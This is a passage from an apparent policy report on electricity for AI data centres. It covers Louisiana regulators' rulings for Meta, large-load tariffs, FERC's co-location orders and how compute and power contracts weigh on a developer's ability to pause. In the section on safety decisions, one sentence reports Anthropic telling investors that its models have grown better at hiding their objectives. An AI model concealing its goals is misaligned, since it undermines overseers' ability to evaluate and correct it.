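In July 2026 an administrative law judge, Melanie Verzwyvelt, recommended that Meta hand over evidence on jobs, economic impact and power demand that advocacy groups had requested in the case about the seven extra plants. Meta argued that the information was irrelevant and could expose trade secrets. On 12 August the commissioners sided with Meta by three votes to one (WRKF, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026). Unlike the nuclear cases, this one includes a documented decision that went against the advice of the agency's own judge and favoured an AI developer.

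The commission's chairman, Eric Skrmetta, also holds the fourth-highest post at the Department of Energy. The department promotes energy projects, while a Louisiana commissioner is supposed to protect the state's customers. This is a conflict of obligation regardless of how Skrmetta has voted on matters involving Meta.

The commissioners may simply believe the project is good for the state. Richland Parish is in a region with a long history of poverty, and Governor Jeff Landry has ordered faster grid connections for large industrial projects. Meta says the enlarged site will create 1,000 permanent jobs, but it has not explained how it arrived at that number, and the commission has declined to require an explanation.

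Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires that a company acted deliberately to shape a decision and that the decision made the public worse off. The ghostwritten motions are good evidence of deliberate action, but by the utility rather than Meta. Whether the public is worse off depends on whether Meta stays and on what the plants are worth in the 2040s.

Meta is allowed to keep a forecast secret, but a charity that wants to question it before the commission must now disclose its donors. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* reports that the commission has approved a directive requiring every organisation that takes part in its cases to disclose all its sources of funding. The Alliance has an interest in the matter, as it will have to comply.

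Louisiana's voters elect the commissioners, and two of the five seats were open in November 2026, including Skrmetta's. AI developers and utilities could therefore also seek influence through campaign donations, which are easier to check than most channels because candidates have to report them. Elections can work against a utility too. Georgia's voters removed two commissioners in November 2025 after a campaign about electricity bills. The outgoing commission approved Georgia Power's new gas plants the following month, before the winners took office.

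The commissioners voted four to one in April 2026 to fast-track the seven plants, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026). Their decision is due on 16 December. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission created its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

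### Large-load tariffs

Instead of negotiating each contract in private, a utility can publish one set of rates and terms for all its very large customers, known as a large-load tariff. Most of these tariffs combine a few protections:

- A minimum bill makes the customer pay for most of the capacity it reserved. With an 80 percent minimum, a data centre that reserves 1,000 MW and uses 300 MW still pays for 800 MW.
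- An exit fee covers some or all of the remaining payments if the customer leaves early.
- Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, makes sure that the money exists if the customer goes bankrupt.
- Upfront payments cover equipment before the utility orders it.
- A ramp schedule fixes how fast demand will grow, so that the utility does not build for a data centre that arrives years late.

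The number of large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, and they increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees and ramp schedules, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research described by Martucci (2026). The average size at which a customer must join has also risen, which spares ordinary factories but leaves more medium-sized data centres on standard rates. Most states, including those that Entergy serves in the Southeast, still lacked effective safeguards when S&P Global reported on the expansion.

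A tariff for large customers protects households only from the costs it covers. *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) created a new rate class for large customers in August 2026 and avoided raising household rates. But TVA is also paying to keep old coal plants open for longer. In November it announced a $1.7 billion data-centre deal under the new tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*), and it plans a 1.5 GW gas plant by 2032. If rising demand is the reason for the coal and gas plants, and the new rate class does not pay for them, households will have to.

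TVA has no shareholders, so it lacks Entergy's profit motive, but it still benefits from data centres. They helped raise its net income by $220 million in the first nine months of its financial year, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income*. TVA's board sets its rates, and no state commission reviews them.

An Indiana law passed in May 2025, HEA 1007, sets up a procedure for utilities that want to build for very large customers. According to Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*, opponents soon complained about Indiana Michigan Power's use of it. They said the utility proposed to spend, by their estimate, more than $7 billion on plants for Amazon and Google data centres without assigning the data centres the 80 percent of costs that politicians had promised they would cover.

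NIPSCO, which serves northern Indiana, created a separate company to build and own the plants for its largest customers, starting with Amazon. E&E News' *Indiana utility’s data center strategy finds a test case with Amazon* quoted NIPSCO's president as saying the company had "kind of cracked that code". The advantage over Louisiana's structure is that if Amazon left, the unpaid cost would stay with a company that does not serve households, and the utility would have to ask openly to move it onto household bills. On-site power plants also avoid the problem, because the data centre pays for them, but they escape much of the regulation.

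### Whether data centres raise or lower other people's bills

Large customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average of 10 cents each. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving it adds $150 million to the utility's costs, the average falls to 9.6 cents, because the cost of the existing poles, wires and offices is spread over more electricity. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents.

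The evidence so far suggests that data centres have usually covered the cost of serving them. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review of existing studies, found "no evidence that data centers have been historically subsidized by other customers" under current rates. Some of the studies found that data centres paid more than they cost to serve. Martin and Peskoe's argument is mainly about what utilities can do when contracts are secret and commissions are weak, although their subtitle, *How Utility Ratepayers Are Paying for Big Tech's Power*, seems to contradict E3's finding.

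The two findings are compatible because E3 studied past years when many utilities had spare capacity and a new customer added little cost, whereas Entergy has to build ten plants. E3 says that preventing cost shifts will depend on commissions regularly updating how they divide costs between groups of customers.

Even when the average cost falls, customers may not benefit. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, writes that some utilities combine new cost estimates with old sales figures when they ask for a rate increase. In the example above, a utility would divide $1.15 billion by the old 10 billion kilowatt-hours and charge 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would then sell 12 billion kilowatt-hours and collect $230 million more than its costs. A commission can prevent this by requiring both figures to come from the same year.

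Google's deal in Indiana shows why it is hard to judge a utility's promises. AES Indiana (2026) told customers that its agreement to supply a Google data centre in Monrovia would save them $770 million over fifteen years, and that Google would pay all the energy and infrastructure costs. Indiana's commission issued its order on the case in October 2026. Spread evenly over the utility's 533,000 customers, the saving is about $8 a month each. A typical household's bill rose by $43 a month between July 2023 and July 2026, according to *Citizen Power* (2026), the newsletter of the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition. The data centre was still under construction, so it probably explains little of that rise, but customers would have a hard time noticing an $8 saving when bills change by that much.

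### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 the White House asked AI developers to sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Meta signed, promising to cover the direct costs of the infrastructure it needs (The Hayride, *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center*, 2026). In July the White House expanded the pledge while Congress worked on bills to write similar protections into law (Patel, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, 2026).

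A public promise matters to a company that needs permission to build in dozens of communities. But a Louisiana household has no obvious way to enforce Meta's promise and can't read the contract to check whether Meta is keeping it. The word "direct" also excludes a lot. Meta could keep its promise in full for fifteen years and still leave $1.6 billion unpaid on the first three plants. The pledge covers bills but not taxes, so it does not prevent Entergy from seeking about $237 million in property tax relief for the grid upgrades, as The Hayride also reported.

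A law could deal with most of this by requiring a data centre, before its contract ends, to repay the full cost of any plant built for it or guarantee the balance. The law would also need to keep any guaranty attached to the data centre when the owner sells it. State commissions already have the power to impose both conditions, and Louisiana's could do so on 16 December.

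## Federal rules for connecting data centres to power plants and the grid

State commissions decide how much households in places like Louisiana pay for an AI developer's power plants, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage lines between states. An AI developer can try to avoid paying for those lines by putting its data centre next to a power plant, and FERC has spent the past two years deciding the terms on which developers may do so. These decisions also test FERC's independence, because the energy secretary has asked it for a particular rule and OpenAI has asked it for special treatment.

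### Why build beside a power plant

Co-location means wiring a data centre directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its grid connection. The industry calls this supply "behind the meter" because the power never passes through the meter at the grid connection.

Co-locating with a power plant appeals to data centres mainly because it is faster. A data centre that joins the grid in the ordinary way has to wait while engineers study its effects and the utility builds lines and transformers, whereas an existing reactor already has its lines. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes "significant delays" in connecting plants and customers to PJM and says data centres have preferred co-location because it gets them power sooner.

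Co-location can also be cheaper. PJM's transmission charges depend on how much power a customer takes from the grid when demand in its area peaks, so a data centre that takes no grid power at that hour avoids them. In the Amazon case described below, opponents estimated that a 480 MW data centre would avoid up to $140 million a year in utility charges, including local wires and taxes, or about $34 per MWh.

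Under the earlier assumptions about idle chips, equipment that needs 480 MW loses about $7.9 million in value a day. Avoiding eighteen days of delay is therefore worth as much as avoiding a year of charges.

### What the data centre still takes from the grid

A grid needs more generating capacity than its highest expected demand, because plants break down and forecasts go wrong. The excess is the reserve margin. A region with a peak demand of 100,000 MW and 120,000 MW of plants has a reserve margin of 20 percent.

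If a region has 120,000 MW of plants for 100,000 MW of demand, its reserve margin is 20 percent. When a 1,000 MW data centre joins the grid in the ordinary way, the region needs another 1,200 MW of capacity to keep that margin, and the data centre's supplier pays for its share. If the data centre instead takes the whole output of a 1,000 MW reactor behind the meter, the region has 119,000 MW of plants left for the original 100,000 MW of demand and needs another 1,000 MW to get back to 20 percent.

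The two cases differ by only 200 MW, the data centre's own reserve. This small difference weakens the common complaint that co-location takes power from everyone else. Experts for the owner of the Susquehanna plant similarly argued to FERC that a data centre that would be built anyway has the same effect on market prices wherever it connects.

The better objection is that when the reactor stops, the data centre must shut down, run on its own generators, or draw on reserves that other customers paid for. It also depends on the grid in smaller ways, relying on other plants to hold frequency and voltage steady and to restart the system after a blackout. PJM told Maryland's state commission in 2024 that any co-located customer connected to its system benefits from these services. A nuclear plant can't simply disconnect from the grid, because it needs an outside supply of electricity to run safely.

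### Amazon and the Susquehanna plant

FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) gives the history of the best-known case. Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania has two reactors of 1,260 MW each. In 2023 PJM changed its connection agreement with the plant to allow 300 MW of data centres behind the meter, 150 MW for each reactor. Nobody objected, and FERC approved the change by letter.

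That November one of the reactors stopped unexpectedly. The data centre should have taken power from the other reactor, but it drew from the grid for several hours. Talen's subsidiary paid for the service and installed equipment to prevent a repeat.

In March 2024 Talen announced that it was selling the campus to Amazon, for $650 million according to the American Public Power Association. Amazon planned a 960 MW data centre there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. In June PJM asked FERC to raise the limit on direct supply from 300 to 480 MW, the most PJM thought the plant could provide without grid upgrades. Under the new agreement, the data centre was not "network load", the category of demand that pays for transmission.

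Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), objected that the data centre would use the grid without paying for it, and that this might shift $140 million a year in costs to others. Talen's subsidiary replied that this was only what the local utility would have charged if the data centre had been its customer. The utility had built nothing for Amazon, so it had no such cost to pass on. This is a good answer to the $140 million figure, but it leaves open whether Amazon should help pay for existing lines.

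Both sides had money at stake. Constellation, which wanted clear rules for similar deals, accused opponents of wanting to build more transmission lines, on which utilities earn a profit. PJM's independent market monitor, which owns no plants or lines, also asked FERC to reject the agreement or hold a hearing. It said the idea that a data centre at a nuclear plant can be fully isolated from the grid was an "illusion".

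FERC rejected the agreement on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one because PJM had not justified departing from FERC's standard contract for connecting power plants. A grid operator that wants different terms must show that something unusual about the plant makes them necessary. PJM had copied many of the agreement's terms from general guidance it had written for all co-located customers, so it could hardly argue that Susquehanna was unusual. Many accounts, including Pendleton and Schuessler's, say that FERC rejected the agreement because other customers might bear the costs, but FERC did not rule on who should pay. It wrote that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved".

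The decision is therefore weak evidence that FERC will protect households from such deals, but it does show that the agency would not let PJM set a general policy through one company's contract. Commissioner Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, wrote that the arrangement might be acceptable with better evidence.

The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. He pointed out that the new agreement added safety equipment and reporting duties, and he would have approved it with regular public reports on how it worked. PPL, which owns the local lines, supported the agreement for similar reasons. The rejection left the 300 MW already approved in place without the extra protections.

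Phillips also wrote that the rejection endangered national security by putting America's lead in AI at risk. His sources included a White House memorandum and a filing by Constellation and Vistra, which had an interest in similar deals. Companies may make such arguments openly, and this one was public, so others could respond. Christie replied that the danger to national security was "simply unproven on this record".

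FERC upheld the rejection in April 2025, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025), and Talen's subsidiary took the case to a federal appeals court. Without waiting for the result, Talen and Amazon signed a 2025 contract that moved the supply to the front of the meter, so the power reaches Amazon through the ordinary grid. Amazon's demand now appears in PJM's plans, and Amazon pays for lines and reserves like other grid customers. The contract still commits existing reactors to one buyer and adds no new plant.

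### Paying for part of the grid

In February 2025, FERC ordered PJM to defend its rules on co-location or propose better ones. That December, FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found the rules unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and offered no suitable service to customers willing to limit their use of the grid. FERC told PJM to add three new services to the existing one.

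| Service | What the customer gets | When the grid is short of power |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | PJM plans for the data centre's full demand, whatever the plant beside it can supply | PJM cuts it late |
| Interim service | Temporary supply until the upgrades for network service are ready | PJM cuts it early |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount, for which PJM plans and buys capacity | PJM treats it like network service |
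| Non-firm contract demand | Power from the grid only when there is room | PJM cuts it early |

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that PJM would buy capacity only for the firm service a customer reserves. For example, a 1,000 MW data centre beside a reactor might reserve 200 MW of firm service. If the reactor stopped, the data centre would have to cut its demand to 200 MW or supply the other 800 MW from its own generators.

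FERC settled many of the details in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Customers must install equipment that physically limits how much power they take, because FERC doubted that fines alone would stop a data centre from drawing power in an emergency. Customers that exceed their reservation pay twice the firm rate. PJM had wanted to end a customer's service after one failure to obey an order to cut demand, but FERC required it to wait for a second.

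The free-rider problem is only partly solved. A customer may stay connected to the grid without reserving any power. It will pay for frequency control and the plants that restart the system after a blackout, but FERC found too little evidence to justify a further charge for staying connected. In December, Commissioner Judy Chang had argued for a minimum charge, according to Certrec, a compliance consultancy.

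FERC also limited an older discount for customers with their own generators. PJM used to subtract all the power they generated on site before calculating transmission charges, so a 500 MW customer with 500 MW of generators could pay nothing. PJM can now subtract at most 50 MW, so that customer would pay on 450 MW. Customers with contracts in place by 18 December 2025 can keep the old terms until the contracts end, including any renewals the contracts already allow. Companies that had contracts by that date will therefore pay less than competitors with identical equipment.

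None of the new services has started. PJM proposed June 2029, and FERC asked it to explain whether any could begin sooner.

### The national rule that FERC did not write

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used his legal power to propose rules for FERC to consider. According to the energy news site Latitude Media, he wanted FERC to take authority over connecting large customers everywhere, standardise the connection studies, and make those customers pay for all the grid upgrades they needed. Customers willing to have their power cut when demand is high would get a study in as little as 60 days.

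OpenAI asked FERC to designate the largest projects as being in the "national interest", which would have given them a faster federal process. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, instead urged FERC to respect the states' role.

On 18 June 2026, all five FERC commissioners instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators under the agency's authority to justify its rules for large customers or propose new ones. The operators had to address how they study connection requests, who pays for upgrades, and what they offer customers who can reduce demand. FERC did not create OpenAI's fast lane or require the 60-day studies.

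In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed "exclusive authority" over how operators study transmission service for large customers. According to the law firm Steptoe, FERC also asserts authority over connecting a generator that has a data centre beside it, but not over other large customers' connections, and states still decide who may sell electricity to a data centre. Press accounts that described FERC as declining to claim jurisdiction were therefore only partly right. Commissioner David LaCerte wrote that FERC had shown "considerable restraint" and that he was prepared to play "jurisdictional hardball" if the operators' answers were inadequate.

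FERC's choice of separate orders over a national rule is moderate evidence of its independence. Agencies seldom turn down extra power, and FERC did so while a cabinet secretary was urging it to accept. But it also had a practical reason. Its chairman, Laura Swett, said separate orders would be quicker, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026), and a rule would almost certainly have led to lawsuits over jurisdiction. FERC also left itself free to write a rule later. It shared Wright's aim of connecting data centres quickly but disagreed with him about the method.

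FERC's refusal of OpenAI's request may be more informative, because the request is on the public record. In the nuclear cases, no one has produced a request from a large AI developer for a particular regulatory decision.

### Signs of pressure

Some commissioners sound as if they are campaigning for AI. LaCerte wrote that the country must move "at breakneck pace to win the AI race". In a statement published by FERC (2025), Swett called the December 2025 order a step towards security "in the AI revolution". These statements show their priorities, but commissioners can hold such views without being pressured. The greater threat to their independence is that the president can now probably dismiss any of them without cause.

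White House pressure has also not always favoured AI developers. In January 2026 the White House joined the governors of PJM's thirteen states in asking PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants by September and guarantee their prices for fifteen years. They proposed charging the cost to suppliers of new data centres that had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to be cut off at busy times. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy pressed PJM in October to track whether planned data centres are built, so that it can charge the right customers for new plants.

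Two other FERC decisions did suit data centres. In November 2025 PJM's market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could make large customers wait until there was enough capacity to serve them. FERC refused, according to RTO Insider, a trade publication. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan, which would have cut power first to large customers that had not brought new power plants to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

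FERC's concern for state authority in October was consistent with the limits it had accepted in June, when the same principle kept Wright from getting his national rule. A critic could still see a pattern of favouring AI developers, especially given FERC's waiver for Microsoft's supplier at Crane, but the record so far contains no decision that FERC demonstrably changed for an AI developer's benefit.

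The six operators' answers were due in August, but FERC had offered extensions of up to 90 days. All six filed new rules between 13 and 19 November, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). PJM proposed to study new plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had treated as timely for a large customer's request, although PJM's review would also cover power plants. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and publishing costs. FERC normally has 60 days to rule on such filings, so its first decisions should come by mid-January 2027.

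Even good responses to FERC's June order may leave other customers paying for lines that mainly serve data centres. When PJM needs a major regional line for reliability, it divides half the cost among all areas by their share of peak demand and the other half by who uses the line. If a $1 billion line mainly serves data centres in Virginia, an area elsewhere with 5 percent of PJM's peak demand still pays $25 million from the first half alone. The June order asked for published costs and standard agreements to make large customers pay what they owe. Consumer advocates from five states objected that it did not address how PJM divides the cost of upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Chang also worried that agreements may protect other customers poorly if the payments are not tied to the actual cost of serving a data centre.

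### Whether AI developers add capacity

Certrec reported that PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 fell 6,600 MW short of what the region needed, about the output of six or seven large reactors. The shortfall leaves less spare capacity if a heatwave coincides with several plant breakdowns, though it does not mean that blackouts will follow.

The gap could grow. FERC's June order cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. Serving 32 GW with a 20 percent reserve would take about 38 GW of new capacity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, has warned that demand is growing faster than at any time in two decades. It also found that data centres are so large and connect so quickly that planners struggle to forecast what they will need.

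The nuclear deals provide only a little of that capacity. In PJM's region, AI developers are paying for the Crane restart (835 MW), Google's uprates (890 MW), Meta's uprates at Vistra's plants (433 MW) and the Calvert Cliffs expansion (190 MW). These total about 2.3 GW, or 6 percent of the 38 GW, and some of the uprates will not be ready until 2032. Under the same deals, Google and Meta are buying about twice as much power, 4.9 GW, that requires no new construction.

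Those purchases would help the grid only if the plants might otherwise have closed, as Clinton might have. A reactor in PJM is unlikely to close now, because capacity is short and other buyers are waiting.

Meta is supporting the largest additions of any AI developer, ten gas plants in Louisiana that would provide about 7.5 GW, three times as much as the new nuclear capacity in PJM. Entergy can build them because state regulators let it recover the cost from customers. In most of PJM, by contrast, companies build plants at their own risk. FERC has also approved a cap on PJM's auction prices until 2030, which protects households from paying very high prices to existing plants but gives investors less reason to build new ones.

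PJM's planned special auction is meant to solve that by offering long contracts only to new plants. In July, PJM (2026) told FERC that it was still working with its members on the auction's design and on rules for serving large customers when capacity is short. FERC has approved a faster connection process for new plants, which rewards developers who bring their own power. But since the October ruling, PJM has had no approved rule for cutting off a grid-connected data centre before other customers if its owner hasn't brought its own power.

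A thinner reserve also makes the behaviour of data centres more important. Chang warned that the new transmission services mean running the system "tighter" than before and relying more on batteries, automatic controls and backup generators. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If a fault made several large data centres switch to their own generators at once, the grid would suddenly have too much power, and operators would have to cut generation just as fast. They would have to raise it again when the data centres reconnected.

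## Whether power commitments make it harder for an AI developer to slow down

An AI developer that buys twenty years of electricity expects to need it into the 2040s. If it has also promised to delay or halt a dangerous model, keeping that promise could leave expensive equipment idle while the company still had to pay its bills. This creates a conflict of interest within the company, because the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also have to find the money for the computers and the power.

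### Paying for capacity that nobody uses

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. A developer that commits to $10 billion of computing a year and uses $6 billion still owes the other $4 billion. Suppliers insist on these terms because they borrow to build, and lenders want to know who will repay them. The minimum bills in large-load tariffs work the same way.

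Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it filed a prospectus for a public share sale in October 2026 and amended it twice in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies. The investment site inter.capital gives the mid-2026 terms of a contract to rent chips from SpaceX.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
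|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | With 90 days' notice |

Anthropic can leave the first three contracts only if the supplier fails to do something. Deciding that a model was too dangerous to train would not release Anthropic from them. A government ban might not either, since contracts that excuse a company for events beyond its control often still require it to pay.

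Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030. In June, its customers had committed to far less, about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

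OpenAI's position is harder to judge. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts, but OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and its suppliers have not disclosed whether it can cancel $688 billion of that total.

### The cost of an idle gigawatt

Electricity is a small part of what an idle site costs. SpaceX supplies 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, or $41 million a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the chips draw 650 MW in total. At the same price per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would cost $63 million a day.

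That rent includes the building, the electricity and SpaceX's profit. A company that owned its equipment would lose about $16 million a day per gigawatt over five years, at the $30 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon is only $6 million a day per gigawatt if it buys the full 5 GW for ten years. It probably buys less than that, which would make the payment per gigawatt higher.

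A gigawatt of electricity at the illustrative price of $100 per MWh costs $2.4 million a day. A company that stopped using the power could sell it, and at a market price of $70 it would lose $30 per MWh, or $720,000 a day. Selling would be harder for a data centre that has its own plant and cannot export power, but most of the reactor deals use the ordinary grid.

A power contract lasts much longer than the chips it supplies. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Amazon's contract for up to 1.9 GW from Talen runs until 2042, six years after Anthropic's commitment to Amazon ends. Amazon will then have to find another use for the power or sell it, which gives it some reason to buy another set of chips. But twenty years of electricity for a gigawatt costs about $17.5 billion, while four successive sets of chips would cost about $120 billion. It would not make sense to buy the chips just to avoid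 wasting some of the electricity.

The companies with the power contracts are also mostly different from those with the most to lose from a pause. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sign reactor deals and have other profitable businesses. Anthropic mainly rents computers that already have power. Even in its new programme for its own data centres, partners will secure the electricity, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic will owe those partners $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases.

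A power contract adds little to the cost of slowing down. The computing contracts, which are the reason the developer buys the power, add much more.

### How the bills could affect a safety decision

The essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that money biases the decision whether to slow down. It says that competition and the need to pay off debts drive the two leading AI companies. "Debts" isn't quite the right word for Anthropic, which had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Most of what it owes is for computing it has not yet received. But it still needs the money when the bills come due, and it told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

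New models bring in much of the revenue that AI developers need to meet their power commitments. About 80 percent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. A company that holds back a model for six months could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that if the company bought $1 trillion of computing a year and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

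The pressure matters more because dangerous models can be hard to recognise. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline as a result". Executives will often have to weigh an exact bill against a safety team's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar choice at Davis-Besse and allowed the plant to keep running.

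Amodei's record partly contradicts the idea that commitments make executives reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In September 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars committed, he called for the industry to slow down. If the commitments had determined his views, one would expect him to have become less willing to slow down as they grew.

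The slowdown Amodei proposed is easier to reconcile with the bills because pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training". On its own, Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It left limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies and governments. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He gives non-financial reasons, including the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. I can't tell from the essays how much the contracts influenced his position, and Amodei may not know either.

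In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who worries about AI risk, finds the same limits and points out a sharper conflict. Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, yet Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to speed up its own research this way. A prospectus is written to sell shares, though, and Mowshowitz thinks this one understates what Anthropic would give up for safety.

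The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This rule is sensible if the danger already exists and holding back would not reduce it. But it also gives a company with large bills a respectable reason to do what benefits it financially.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it more freedom to accept a loss than most companies have. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trustees with no financial interest in the company choose most of the board, and the shares held by its business partners, including its cloud suppliers, mostly carry no votes. But these arrangements protect directors only from shareholders. A supplier with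 a take-or-pay contract can still demand payment, whatever the company's purpose.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, extra safety rules apply once the company's AI meets the policy's definition of dramatically accelerating research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found a new warning in the November amendment that the company "may imminently meet" that definition. If Anthropic loosened the definition just as its AI was about to meet it, that would be better evidence of bias than anything in the filings so far.

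### Which pauses a company could afford

Companies can reduce the problem of idle equipment by using the chips for something else, renting them out, or asking the supplier to wait. How much this helps depends on which activities stop.

| Pause | Where the chips could go | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays one model | Existing models, or training another | Customers who prefer a rival's newer model |
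| One company stops training advanced models | Serving customers, or rental to rivals | Its technical position, and later its customers |
| One company also withdraws its models from sale | Rental to rivals | Nearly all its revenue |
| Every company stops training advanced models | Serving customers | Payments for capacity that customers don't need |
| A government shuts down all large AI computing | Nowhere | Revenue, while most bills continue |

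Delaying a single model need not leave committed capacity idle. Anthropic was so short of computing in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, at much higher rates than under its long-term contracts. During a delay, it could drop some of those rentals first and save money. Its revenue still grew 47 percent in three months during a period when, in Mowshowitz's view, its models lagged behind rivals' in practical quality. Quarterly growth had been far higher before that, so falling behind probably hurt.

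Stopping all advanced training would free much more capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs were $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers. Customers could not immediately take up four-fifths of its capacity, so Anthropic would have to rent much of it out. This can work, as SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic even though its own AI division competes with Anthropic. But the most likely renter would be another AI developer, which could use the chips to train the kind of model Anthropic had refused to train, so renting them out would protect Anthropic's finances but do little for safety.

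Suppliers might agree to be paid later. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and would lose a large customer if it went bankrupt, but they also compete with it, so they have reasons both to agree and to refuse. The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave, because three months' notice costs about $3.75 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion.

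None of these replies applies if every developer stops at once, because no rival would be left to rent the chips. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the contracts, which suggests that cloud companies couldn't easily replace the lost business. The companies that hold the twenty-year power contracts therefore have their own financial interest in their biggest tenants not stopping.

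By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash would last about fifteen months if it had no revenue. It owes $70.7 billion for computing and leases in the year from October 2026, and about $117 billion a year after that until the end of 2030. Its other costs are about $23 billion a year, based on the third quarter. If it stopped growing but kept selling existing models at the third-quarter rate, the cash would last about two and a half years. Both estimates leave out money from the share sale and any leases it could cancel.

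A halt of several months would therefore be painful but affordable for Anthropic, while a halt of several years would probably bankrupt it unless its suppliers relaxed their terms. Amodei has said that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would run out of money after a complete stop of about that length.

The market could force developers to slow down somewhat, regardless of safety. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower building would let developers concentrate on useful products. That may be true for new contracts, but a company with weak sales and existing power contracts would have more reason to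 release its next model early.

### Asking for power and for limits

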